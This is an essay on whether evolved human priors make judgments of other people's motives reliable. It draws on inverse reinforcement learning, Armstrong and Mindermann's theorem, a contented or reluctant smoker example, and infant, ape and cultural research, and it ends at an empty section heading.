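# Does Natural Selection Make Human Judgments of Other People's Motives Reliable Guides to Their Values?

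## What must be assumed before behavior can show what someone values?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to explain and predict behavior. People use it constantly, mostly without noticing. For example, a driver sees a pedestrian stop at the kerb and glance left, concludes that she wants to cross, and slows down. Philosophers often call this ability folk psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), it requires at least that a person can represent attitudes such as belief and desire, along with what those attitudes are about, and has some understanding of how they relate to one another.

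People can't observe desires directly, so they infer them from behavior, even though most behavior is consistent with many different desires. Observers still tend to reach similar conclusions. According to one evolutionary argument, this agreement is a sign of accuracy because ancestors who could predict what others would do fared better, so natural selection matched human assumptions about motives to people's real motives. Opponents reply that selection favors useful attributions, and that a false attribution can be useful. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers want machines to learn what people value by watching what they do. A machine that interprets behavior the way people do will repeat any errors in human judgment.

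### Two readings of a smoker

A woman buys a pack of cigarettes every morning on her way to work. It is easy to judge that she buys them in order to smoke them. This is a goal attribution, a judgment that a person acted in order to bring about a certain outcome. Her values are harder to judge. She may be a contented smoker, who enjoys cigarettes, knows what they do to her lungs, and has decided that the enjoyment is worth the harm. Or she may be a reluctant smoker, who cares more about her health and resolves most evenings to stop, but each morning gives the next cigarette more weight than she thinks it deserves. Either way, we would forecast that she will buy cigarettes tomorrow. The two readings differ in their value content, the part of an attribution that concerns what a person wants or cares about rather than what she will do.

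A woman who smokes every day may wish to quit and regret each cigarette. A model could predict her purchases very well and still be wrong about what she values. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use nearly the same case to warn people who build software that learns preferences.

Economists have modeled both contented and reluctant smokers. In the "rational addiction" model that Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, smokers know that smoking today will make them want more tomorrow and leave them worse off later, and they smoke when the pleasure outweighs these harms. In Gruber and Köszegi's rival model, published in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), smokers also look ahead but give too much weight to the present. To test whether smokers look ahead at all, Gruber and Köszegi tracked smoking between the dates when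 American states enacted cigarette tax rises and the dates when the rises took effect, using sources that included national birth records, which note whether the mother smokes. Smoking fell in that period, which shows that at least some smokers look ahead. But smokers look ahead in both models, so this does not show whether they are contented or reluctant, and Gruber and Köszegi report that they could not distinguish the two models with their data.

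The models lead to very different tax advice, however. If smokers are contented, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If they give too much weight to the present, it should also account for the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at around 30 dollars a pack, a hundred times their figure for harm to others. The best tax is then at least a dollar a pack higher. Gruber and Köszegi favor the model with present bias because smokers say they want to quit, fail to do so, and look for ways to restrain themselves. These are good reasons, but they will persuade only a reader who already takes a wish stated in the evening as better evidence of a smoker's values than a purchase made the next morning.

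### What the reader brings

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe goal attribution as planning run backwards. The reader starts with a model of how a person with a given goal would act: more or less rationally, taking cheap routes over costly ones, with occasional slips. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then turns the model around:

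$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

A prior is what a reader assumes about likely goals and likely mistakes before seeing the behavior. The last term of the formula contains the assumptions about goals. The term before it contains the assumptions about mistakes, since the probability of an action given a goal depends on how well the reader expects people to pursue their goals. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) uses one prior over what an agent prefers and another over how efficiently it acts, because experiments suggest that infants have expectations of both kinds. Infants also revise their expectations, and stop expecting efficiency from an agent after watching it act inefficiently over several trials.

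Baker and colleagues call the problem of working backwards from actions to goals ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine an answer, and hold that solving it takes strong prior knowledge of what minds contain. In their three experiments, adults watched animated figures cross simple mazes toward various objects and judged what the figures were after. The researchers compared these judgments with several versions of a model that differed only in their prior assumptions about goals. One version allowed a figure to change its goal on the way, and another allowed it to pursue subgoals. The best versions matched people's judgments closely, though a maze with a few objects allows far fewer possible motives than everyday life does.

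If two motives make a behavior equally likely, observing it leaves the prior odds between them unchanged. Suppose a reader initially thinks that three in ten people of this sort are contented smokers and seven in ten are reluctant ones. Suppose also that both kinds buy cigarettes on 95 mornings out of 100. After one purchase, the odds of contentment are 0.3 × 0.95 to 0.7 × 0.95, which is still three to seven. They are the same after a year of purchases. Another reader who starts at nine to one in favor of contentment and watches the same woman for the same year will still be at nine to one.

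People do have definite views about mistakes, and Evans and colleagues tried to find out what they are. They modelled present bias with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by *d* days counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, yet prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, and changes her mind when the thirtieth day arrives. The researchers then showed 120 people a small map on which a figure takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian cafe but eats at a donut store on the way. These subjects had earlier seen signs that the figure preferred the cafe, and they gave the highest ratings to the explanation that it had given in to temptation.

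In another experiment, 50 subjects saw a figure choose the donut chain twice and the cafe once, and 54 percent concluded that it preferred the cafe. The margin of error was seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Still, people who only counted choices would nearly all have said donuts, as would a model without present bias. The study cannot establish whether the subjects were right, because Evans and colleagues judged their algorithm against the subjects' answers. They end the paper by calling for a standard other than human judgment.

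### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) states the problem most sharply. It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program infers an agent's goals from its behavior. The argument uses three objects.

A policy $\pi$ is a complete account of behavior: for every situation, the action the person would take. A reward function $R$ is a formal statement of what an agent wants, giving a number to each action in each situation; here the numbers run from −1 to 1. A planner $p$ is the process, with all its biases, that turns what an agent wants into what it does. Formally it takes in a reward function and gives out a policy. A planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ is one way of splitting behavior into what an agent wants and how well it pursues it, and the pair is compatible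 with the behavior when

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more observation could not resolve any remaining uncertainty. Any two pairs of planner and reward function that yield the same policy are behaviorally equivalent, meaning they predict the same behavior in every situation, including ones that never arise.

**Theorem 1.** For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. Also, for every planner $p$ and every policy $\pi$ that $p$ can produce, there is a reward function $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

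*Proof.* Take any $\pi$ and any $R$. Let $p$ be the planner that gives out $\pi$ no matter which reward function it takes in. Then $p(R) = \pi$. As for the other claim, to say that $p$ can produce $\pi$ is just to say that $p(R) = \pi$ for some $R$. ∎

Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial, and it is. The theorem requires only that some planner fit the behavior for each reward function, so the proof can use a planner whose output doesn't depend on what the person wants. That may seem like cheating, but there are often other planners that fit and look much more like people. The reluctant smoker's planner, for example, turns a reward function that favors health into a daily purchase of cigarettes. The theorem shows that behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that statements about what is do not imply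 any statement about what ought to be without a further assumption.

They then construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy but which nobody would accept as a description of a person. Suppose the woman at the shop door can either buy or walk past, and her policy is to buy. If she is the contented smoker, buying is worth 0.6 and walking past 0.2, and her planner picks the larger number. If she is the reluctant smoker, buying brings 0.4 now and −0.6 later, a total of −0.2, and walking past brings nothing. But her planner counts later rewards at half their value, which gives 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 for buying, so she buys.

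| Pair | Buying | Walking past | The planner's rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented smoker | 0.6 | 0.2 | Take the highest number | Buys |
| Reluctant smoker | 0.4 now, −0.6 later | 0 | Halve later rewards, take the highest total | Buys |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward: $(p_\pi, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | Buy, whatever the rewards | Buys |
| Greedy planner: $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | 1 | 0 | Take the highest immediate reward | Buys |
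| Anti-greedy planner: $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | −1 | 0 | Take the lowest immediate reward | Buys |
| Contented smoker, negated | −0.6 | −0.2 | Take the lowest number | Buys |
| Reluctant smoker, negated | −0.4 now, 0.6 later | 0 | Halve later rewards, take the lowest total | Buys |

With the indifferent planner and zero reward, the woman wants nothing, and buying is something like a reflex. With the greedy planner, the reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, so she wants exactly what she does and never errs. With the anti-greedy planner, she is wrong every time, because each purchase brings her −1 and walking on would have brought her 0.

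The last two rows come from a general method. For any planner $p$, Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$, so it treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards. When $-p$ is applied to the negated reward function, the two reversals cancel: $-p(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$. Every sensible account of a person therefore has a counterpart, $(-p, -R)$, that predicts the same behavior but assigns the opposite values. The contented smoker's counterpart hates cigarettes and always does what she hates. The reluctant smoker's counterpart dislikes the taste, wants the illness, and picks the option that scores lowest in her skewed calculation (−0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, against 0 for walking past).

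The choice among these rows matters to anyone who wants to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about an agent that does not know which reward function to serve. Whatever the agent does, some reward function makes its regret, the shortfall from the best result available, at least half as large as the worst regret possible. In the shop, a helper must either hand over the cigarettes or hide them. If one option is worth 1 to her and the other −1, a wrong choice gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin lowers the expected regret to 1, and the helper cannot guarantee less than that until it knows something about what she wants.

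### Whether better evidence would help

Specialists in inverse reinforcement learning knew about a milder ambiguity long before this. Even if we know the planner is, say, a slightly noisy maximizer, behavior does not fully determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that we can add any bonus for being in a state, provided we subtract the discounted bonus of the next state. These terms cancel along any path, so the policy doesn't change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme example, similar to the greedy pair above, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. If the woman buys on 90 mornings in 100, buying gets −0.11 and walking past gets −2.30, and a noisy maximizer with those rewards also buys on exactly 90 mornings in 100. But these are not her true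 rewards, because each number already includes the value of everything that follows from the act, including the state of her lungs in twenty years.

If we know a person's planner, meaning how she turns rewards into actions, experiments can resolve much of the ambiguity about her rewards. Reward functions that predict the same behavior in one environment can predict different behavior in another, such as one where a smoker can buy a harmless cigarette. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 proof that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines her rewards up to a constant. Experiments can't resolve the ambiguity if the planner is also unknown. A planner specifies behavior in every environment, so whatever the smoker does with the harmless cigarette, for any reward function there is some planner that would produce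 that behavior.

Asking someone what she values doesn't solve the problem, because her answers are also behavior, so a policy that covers all her behavior includes them. A woman might say "I want to quit" because she wants to quit or because she wants her doctor to think well of her. Most people would know how to weigh the remark from its tone and the occasion, but that skill is what needs explaining.

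One could instead look inside the head. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a hand of poker in which Alice, holding a full house, calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Her rewards in this hand under the second motive are the exact negatives of her rewards under the first. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from her cards and calls when it is above half. Another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below half. Anyone who could read the program would know her motive, so facts beyond behavior can help. But they help only if the variable labelled as her cards really stands for her cards, and the variables in a brain don't come with labels.

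*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes a more practical approach. It uses behavior on tasks where the rewards are known to learn how rewards and behavior are related, then uses that relationship to infer the rewards on tasks where they are unknown. This may be enough for many engineering purposes. But it is hard to find tasks where the smoker's rewards are known, since someone must first have decided what she wanted in them. The method also assumes that she errs in the same way everywhere.

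A normative assumption is an assumption about wants or rationality that observing behavior cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who interprets other people must make some. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people routinely judge what others want and where others are being foolish, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reason that if behavior cannot settle these matters, the agreement must come from somewhere else, so people must share priors that they did not learn from observation. A preference for simple explanations would be a natural candidate, but they argue that simplicity does not favor the sensible pairs, a result that needs its own examination.

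The argument shows that these assumptions are not learned from observation, but it doesn't show that they are inborn. Children could get them from the people who raise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one school that takes theory of mind to be a biological inheritance from prehistory and another that compares it to literacy, a skill people acquire from their culture. It also describes psychologists who see the child as a small scientist, testing a theory of mind against evidence. Even in that view the child begins with a basic theory, and by Theorem 1 it would have to, since no evidence about behavior could by itself separate wants from mistakes. People also don't share all of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways.

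### Three meanings of "real motives"

The shared priors are accurate if they lead observers to people's real motives, and "real motives" can mean at least three things.

A proximate motive is the psychological state that causes an action, such as hunger, affection, or the craving that takes the woman into the shop.

An evolutionary function is the effect on reproduction for which a trait or motive was selected. The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished such ultimate causes from proximate ones. *The Exercise–Affect–Adherence Pathway* gives the example of unhealthy eating, whose proximate causes include cravings, food preferences and the sight of food everywhere. Function helps explain why people have the motives they do. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* sorts fifteen human motives by the kinds of outcome that tended to benefit those who achieved them, and includes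 the drive to practice a difficult skill for its own sake. But a boy who practices throwing stones at a post is not trying to have descendants. Knowing a behavior's function also isn't enough to identify its motive. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* describes a debate over why people cooperate, in which shrewd calculation and indignation at cheats are both candidates for the motive behind the same evolved pattern of returning favors. Armstrong and Mindermann consider treating human biases as good solutions to ancestral problems, but this would assume that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they say is "certainly not the case".

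The values a person would endorse on reflection may differ from the desires they act on. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt called a desire about which of one's desires should win a second-order volition. In a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, he says the addict can sensibly describe his craving as "a force other than his own" that drives him to take the drug against his will. Frankfurt contrasted him with a "wanton", who has conflicting desires but no view about which should prevail. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the unwilling addict acts on one of his own desires whether or not he takes the drug. Taking it shows that his desire for the drug won, but not which desire he wanted to win, or whether he cared.

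Much of the disagreement over the smoker is about which of these $R$ should represent. If $R$ represents whatever moves her, the craving belongs in the reward function at full strength, and she is pursuing her wants efficiently. If it represents what she would endorse, some of the craving's force belongs in the planner, as a bias. Even a complete record of her cigarette purchases would not show how to divide the craving between the reward function and the planner.

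The evolutionary argument concerns proximate motives, the states that are about to move someone to act. An ancestor predicting whether a neighbor would share meat or steal it needed to know those states. Their function made no difference to the prediction, and the neighbor's considered ideals mattered only so far as he was likely to act on them. An AI meant to serve people has to know their proximate motives to predict what they will do and how they will react to its help. It also has to know what they would endorse to tell help from mere compliance. Otherwise it will keep fetching cigarettes for a woman who wishes it would stop. People interpreting someone's behavior usually judge both together, from one set of assumptions. Because behavior alone leaves both uncertain, they fill the gap with shared priors, which raises the question of what makes those priors trustworthy.

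## Why would natural selection make people accurate readers of motives?

One answer is that the priors are trustworthy because of where they came from. In steps, the evolutionary argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped the priors that people use to attribute goals.
2. Selection favored these priors because they helped people predict conspecifics, that is, other members of their species.
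3. The priors predicted well because they were roughly true.
4. So the priors are reliable: when people use them on one another, they tend to arrive at true attributions.

Several philosophers and psychologists have defended parts of this reliability argument, but they disagree about what people inherited and why it should be true.

### Four versions of the argument

Tooby and Cosmides (1995) give the clearest statement of the idea that selection rewarded prediction in "The language of the eyes as an evolved language of mind", their foreword to *Mindblindness*, Simon Baron-Cohen's book on autism. They start from the fact that no human has ever seen a thought or an intention. A child who learned only by noticing which things occur together would never connect a glance with a want, because she never observes the want. Selection can get around this problem because chance produced people with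 different ways of guessing at minds, and over many generations the better guessers left more descendants. Tooby and Cosmides call the result the best "betting" system. It uses outward signs, such as the direction of someone's gaze, to fill in a ready-made model of what that person believes and wants.

The same foreword contains a comparison that fits badly with the claim that the priors are true. Tooby and Cosmides write that the brain invents color and projects it onto objects, which don't have it themselves. This is useful because it lets us recognize the same object in different light. They then say that people "paint" beliefs and desires onto one another too. If so, attributing a motive to someone might be useful even if it matches nothing in that person. Tooby and Cosmides don't go that far, since they also write that selection found cues that "reliably signaled" real mental states.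 Color judgments do track something, roughly how surfaces reflect light, so perhaps attributions of motive also track something while misdescribing it.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends the whole argument in *The Case for Innate Knowledge*, a chapter of his book *Human Knowledge and Human Nature*. He begins with beliefs in general. We act on beliefs and desires together, and a plan based on a false belief usually fails. A traveler who is wrong about the direction of an oasis may happen to find a different one, but such luck evens out over evolutionary time. He concludes that any beliefs selection has built into us should be at least close to the truth.

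He then turns to folk psychology, by which he means the common-sense generalizations about minds that hold in every culture. For example, injuries cause pain, people mostly believe what they see, and they normally do what they think will get them what they want. Carruthers thinks there are thousands of these generalizations, and that children have mastered many of them by the end of their fourth year, although adults almost never state them. A parent may say that Daddy has gone shopping to get supper without adding that Daddy wants food, believes the house has none, and thinks the shops are the best place to find some. Children couldn't learn all this by introspection either, because many of the beliefs behind an action never come to mind when we act. He concludes that much of folk psychology is innate and that experience only triggers it.

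Inheriting an understanding of how minds work would also have helped children survive. A child who had to work this out before she could learn anything from her parents would lose time in the years when a warning about snakes might save her life.

Carruthers gives two arguments that folk psychology is true. The first is that it succeeds in practice, since people with quite different religions can build a wall together or arrange to meet in a strange city. He thinks this is better evidence than the survival of belief in magic in flourishing societies, because all cooperation depends on folk psychology, whereas magic is peripheral to practical life. The second argument is that these beliefs would have no reason to be innate unless they were true. This is somewhat circular, because Carruthers assumes that folk psychology is largely true when he argues that inheriting it would have been an advantage,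 and then counts its innateness as evidence that it is true. To avoid the circularity, he has to base his claim that folk psychology is innate on what children could not have learned, and his claim that it is true on its success.

Carruthers also answers several objections. One is that selection can preserve useless by-products of useful traits, and innate beliefs might be among them. He replies that it is very hard to see how this could happen, which challenges the critic to give an example but doesn't rule one out. Another is that evolved responses can go wrong, as when ducklings follow the first moving thing they see, even if it is a human being. He replies that a duckling almost always sees its mother first, while folk psychology has to work in every environment and alongside every set of local customs, and he finds it "hard to see how anything could serve this purpose except the truth".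 A third objection is that false beliefs can be useful, since believing that a medicinal plant is magical could help the people who live near it. He replies that selection needs a belief to be useful for far longer than human history and in many different conditions. That seems right about plants, but it is less convincing about errors that do no harm to the person judging motives in any environment.

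His argument about speed is also incomplete. He says perception trades accuracy for speed because it is better to run from a tiger that isn't there than to react slowly to one that is. He thinks innate beliefs escape this pressure because nobody has to form them quickly. But people do have to apply their priors quickly, for example when a stranger reaches for a stone, and natural selection could favor a prior that leans toward hostile motives for the same reason it favors perception that sometimes detects tigers that aren't there.

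Carruthers also limits his claim. He says that we learn what a particular person wants by watching her, and that a visitor to a foreign country can't take much for granted about what people there value. The generalizations he considers innate imply that the woman at the shop wants something and believes the cigarettes will provide it, but we can't infer from them whether she is contented or how much weight she gives to her health. Her behavior leaves those questions open too.

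Jerry Fodor's case for common-sense psychology in *Psychosemantics* (1987) rests almost entirely on successful prediction. If a stranger phones from Arizona to invite him to lecture and Fodor says which flight he will take, the stranger can count on finding him at the airport when it arrives. No physical theory the stranger could use would predict this, but common-sense psychology does so easily. At the end of the book, Fodor imagines designing a social species. He would give its members innate, roughly true knowledge of the species' psychology, so that they would not have to learn it. Still, he distrusted Darwinian explanations of the mind, and in 2010 he co-wrote a book attacking the theory of natural selection. His argument from successful prediction would be equally strong whether common-sense psychology evolved or was invented.

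Daniel Dennett's version concerns the evolution of the person whose mind we are reading. In essays from the 1970s and 1980s, he describes the intentional stance, in which we treat someone as a rational agent, work out what she ought to believe and want given her situation, and predict that she will do what makes sense. He argues that this works because evolution designed people to be mostly rational, with mostly true beliefs and mostly sensible desires. A reader who assumes rationality will therefore usually be right, even if she learned that assumption rather than inheriting it. But the stance is least reliable when someone acts against her own better judgment, as the reluctant smoker does.

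Fodor and Dennett also disagree about what would make an attribution true. For Fodor, a desire is an inner state that causes action, so a theory could predict well and still be wrong about the causes. For Dennett, having a desire is little more than behaving as the stance predicts. He accepts that two interpretations might predict equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. On his view, it is a short step from good predictions to true attributions, but those attributions may not settle whether a smoker is contented or reluctant.

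### What infants expect

If people inherit priors about goals, signs of them should appear in infants before they have had much chance to learn. In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed babies of six and nine months a hand that repeatedly grasped one of two toys. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that after the toys switched places, the babies looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy than when it grasped the same one again. Psychologists usually treat longer looking as a sign of surprise, which suggests the babies had expected the hand to keep pursuing the same toy. Infants don't infer a goal from every sequence of grasps, however. In later work by Duh and Wang, 14-month-olds attributed a goal to someone who behaved inconsistently only if she had begun with three actions in a row on the same object.

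*When shapes are more than shapes* summarizes a theory by the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra about how infants interpret actions. In their theory, infants relate an action to a goal and to the physical obstacles in the way, and assume that agents pursue their goals by the most efficient means. Given any two of the action, the goal and the obstacles, an infant can work out the third. For example, if a figure jumps over a wall to reach a ball, the jump makes sense. If the wall disappears and the figure still jumps, the infant should be surprised.

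*Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* reports one test of this kind. The researchers showed 24 one-year-olds a figure heading for an object after a helper had removed an obstacle from its path. The infants looked longer when the figure took a needless detour than when it went straight there. The Bayes factor was about 324, meaning the data were that many times more probable if infants expect efficiency than if they don't. This experiment was a control for an earlier main experiment, in which the researchers did not find the understanding of *helping* they were looking for.

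Expecting people to act efficiently means assuming that they plan well and make few mistakes. A reader who applied this assumption strictly to the woman at the shop would conclude that she wants her cigarettes and doesn't object to wanting them. Infants may also assume that people don't work against themselves. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* describes an experiment in which nine-month-olds saw one hand reach for a block while another hand stopped it. The hands belonged either to one person or to two. The researchers concluded that infants expect a single agent to act coherently. Someone who relied only on that expectation would be puzzled by Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who fights his own desire for the drug.

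Babies might still learn these expectations from their own actions. Three-month-olds can't yet reach for things, but in a well-known experiment, some wore "sticky mittens" that let them pick up toys. These infants looked longer when another person changed the target of her reach, while infants who hadn't worn the mittens did not. In *Infant action understanding* (2024), infants who had practiced pulling things with a cane were later better at imitating the goal of an adult using a tool. But Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026), in *Exploring infant action processing*, point out that training also gives infants information about causes and patterns, and that this information, rather than the movement itself, could explain the effect.

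Other researchers have found that infants have expectations about people's actions without any training. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed 152 three-month-olds films of people reaching for objects by direct or roundabout routes. The infants looked longer at a roundabout reach if the hand changed the object on contact, but the effect vanished if a short gap separated the hand from the change. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, ran five experiments with 117 infants of about the same age, which supported the idea that babies see a reach as having some purpose but stay open-minded about which. If infants start with so few assumptions about what people want, the inherited prior over goals may be nearly flat, and most of what adults assume about what people are likely to want would have to come from somewhere else.

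Still, a three-month-old has spent three months watching people. Watching alone can't explain everything, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an infant needs some assumption to start from. But one assumption, such as that people act efficiently, might be enough, and the infant could learn the rest.

### Replications

Looking-time experiments have always raised doubts. A display that breaks a rule about goals often also looks different from what came before, and a baby might be responding only to that difference. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 published and unpublished studies of early reasoning about objects and people, with 1,899 infants between three and twelve months old. They found that perceptual and conceptual novelty each affect looking independently. So the surprise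 in any single experiment may be partly, but not entirely, about shapes and positions.

Showing that infants predict goals in advance is harder. In 2012 Cannon and Woodward let 11-month-olds watch a hand repeatedly grasp one of two objects, switched the objects' positions, and then showed the hand starting to reach and stopping halfway. The infants looked ahead to the familiar object in its new place. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, repeated the study in several laboratories and found that infants instead anticipated the path the hand had taken before and ignored the goal. This undermines the claim that babies use goals to forecast behavior, which is the purpose of identifying goals according to the reliability argument. It doesn't directly contradict Woodward's original result, since an infant who can't predict an action quickly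 enough may still be surprised by it afterward.

Toddlers do better. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, with 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months in 37 laboratories and 703 adults in 34. Everyone watched an animated game of hide-and-seek in which one figure hides in one of two boxes and another goes after it through a forked tunnel. Eye trackers recorded which exit the viewers watched while the chaser was inside the tunnel. In the opening scenes the chaser had seen the other figure hide, and both toddlers and adults looked ahead to the correct exit, which shows that they understood what the chaser wanted.

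In some test scenes the chaser watched the other figure move to a final hiding place, and in others it stood behind a door and saw none of this. Adults favored the correct exit only when the chaser had watched. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025), a dissertation by one of the researchers, reports that toddlers looked toward the correct exit in both cases, and more strongly when the chaser had not watched. They seem to have expected the chaser to get what it wanted whether or not it could have known where to look. The laboratories also excluded more than a third of the toddlers they tested, and Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether the children lacked the idea of ignorance or could not show it in this task.

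The evidence that infants understand false beliefs has held up less well. In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman searched for a toy where it really was, although she had not seen it move there. In 2007, Southgate and colleagues reported that two-year-olds looked in anticipation toward the place where a person falsely believed an object was. Zimmer lists two published failures to replicate the 2005 study and five for the 2007 study. She also cites a meta-analysis that found signs of publication bias, and a review in which failures and partial replications outnumbered successes once the reviewers included unpublished work. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* explains that some researchers think the infants who passed had followed a rule of thumb, such as "people go to where they last saw something."

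### Great apes

Traits that humans share with other apes probably go back to a common ancestor, long before anyone could have taught them in words. Research on apes' mind-reading began in 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff reported that a chimpanzee could infer what a human was trying to do. Moore's *The cultural evolution of mind-modelling* (2020) describes later findings that chimpanzees avoid food that a dominant rival has seen, and that they call to warn companions who haven't noticed a sleeping snake. In 2016 Krupenye and colleagues reported that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked ahead to where a person with a false belief would search, though Moore noted in 2020 that nobody had yet replicated this result.

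The apes' abilities may not extend much further. Morton writes in *Folk Psychology* that apes fail versions of the classic false-belief tests, as though they could grasp that another ape doesn't know where the food is but not that it believes the food is somewhere else. He wrote before Krupenye's study, when most specialists had moved away from an earlier view that apes have nearly all the ingredients of human mindreading. Morton doesn't find it puzzling that folk psychology evolved. Early humans who hunted together had to keep track of who could see what, and those who could mislead others, or resist being misled, would also have gained from keeping track of what others wanted. But he offers these as possible routes and says we don't know enough to choose among them.

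Even the abilities that apes and infants share may not have evolved specifically for reading minds. Moore describes psychologist Cecilia Heyes's view that general capacities for memory, attention and associative learning can explain the results of the nonverbal tests. Other researchers, including Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill, propose an evolved but limited system that tracks which objects an agent has seen without representing beliefs as such. Both views are compatible with infants and apes predicting behavior well in simple cases, but they differ on whether natural selection produced an ability specifically for this.

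### The case for culture

Heyes and Chris Frith argued in 2014 that adult theory of mind is a set of tools that earlier people invented, later generations improved and each child has to learn. Moore develops the idea through language. People attribute beliefs with sentences such as "Felix believes that Zoë is in the office", in which one clause sits inside another. The inner clause can be false while the whole sentence is true, so anyone who masters the construction has a way to represent a false belief. Moore argues that early languages probably lacked this construction, and that people without it could not yet reason about beliefs in this way.

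Most of his evidence comes from a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. A boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, his mother moves it, and the child being tested has to say where Maxi will look when he returns. Children under four usually say where the chocolate really is. Children pass earlier if their mothers often use verbs like "think" and "know". Deaf children with hearing parents, who often get little usable language in their first years, pass much later than deaf children whose parents sign. In Samoa, where people regard minds as opaque and consider it improper to discuss what others are thinking, most children don't pass until they are eight, and a third of those aged ten to twelve still do badly. The Samoan result is less clear than the others, since a child raised with that taboo might also hesitate to answer a stranger's question about what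 Maxi thinks.

After a school for deaf children opened in Nicaragua in 1977, its pupils created a new sign language, which grew richer as younger children arrived and learned it. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested adults from different generations of the school. Those who had come early and learned a rudimentary version did worse on false-belief tasks than those who came later, though both groups had been communicating for years. Over the two years of the study, some of the early signers learned more signs for mental states, and their performance improved too. It seems that even a long social life is not always enough to teach someone to reason about false beliefs, and that language has to contribute something as well.

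Moore notes, however, that some stroke patients who have lost the grammar needed to form sentences with one clause inside another can still reason about false beliefs. Language, if necessary at all, is therefore needed only to acquire the skill. Moore also notes that three-year-olds who practiced talking about deceptive objects, such as an eraser that looked like a car, got better at this reasoning when the adult contrasted people's differing attitudes, even if she never used such sentences.

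Twin studies can't settle whether natural selection made people accurate readers of motives, because they examine differences between children, and the reliability argument concerns what people have in common. If identical twins resemble each other in theory of mind much more than fraternal twins do, genes explain some of those differences. In 1999 Claire Hughes and Alexandra Cutting reported a strong genetic influence among three-year-olds. In 2005 Hughes and colleagues studied 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins and attributed most of the variation to the children's environments, including the family influences that also shaped their verbal ability. Neither result shows whether selection produced the ability itself, since a trait that selection had made universal could show no heritable variation. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, for example, and most of the variation in the number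 of legs comes from accidents, even though legs evolved. Heritable variation isn't proof of selection for a skill either, because it can be considerable in a culturally learned skill such as reading.

Almost all of this evidence concerns beliefs, especially false ones. The early Nicaraguan signers failed a test about where someone would look for an object, but that gives no reason to think they couldn't tell that he wanted it. German children use the same kind of clause to talk about desires and beliefs, yet Moore reports that they understand talk of desire earlier. The evidence therefore suggests that children assume early, and without much language, that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently. Other apes seem to share these assumptions at least partly. The more elaborate understanding of beliefs seems to come later and to depend on conversation.

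Much of what readers use to interpret the smoker's motives depends on conversation. Morton suggests that children begin with a basic theory that people have aims, information and feelings, and that this theory does not distinguish between what someone wants, needs and would like. Children learn those distinctions with the vocabulary of their culture. He calls the suggestion speculative, and unlike Gergely and Csibra, he thinks the basic theory does not assume rationality. If he is right about the vocabulary, people may inherit the tendency to see a woman at a shop door as trying to get something, and learn from those around them how to ask whether she really wants it.

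### If the priors are cultural

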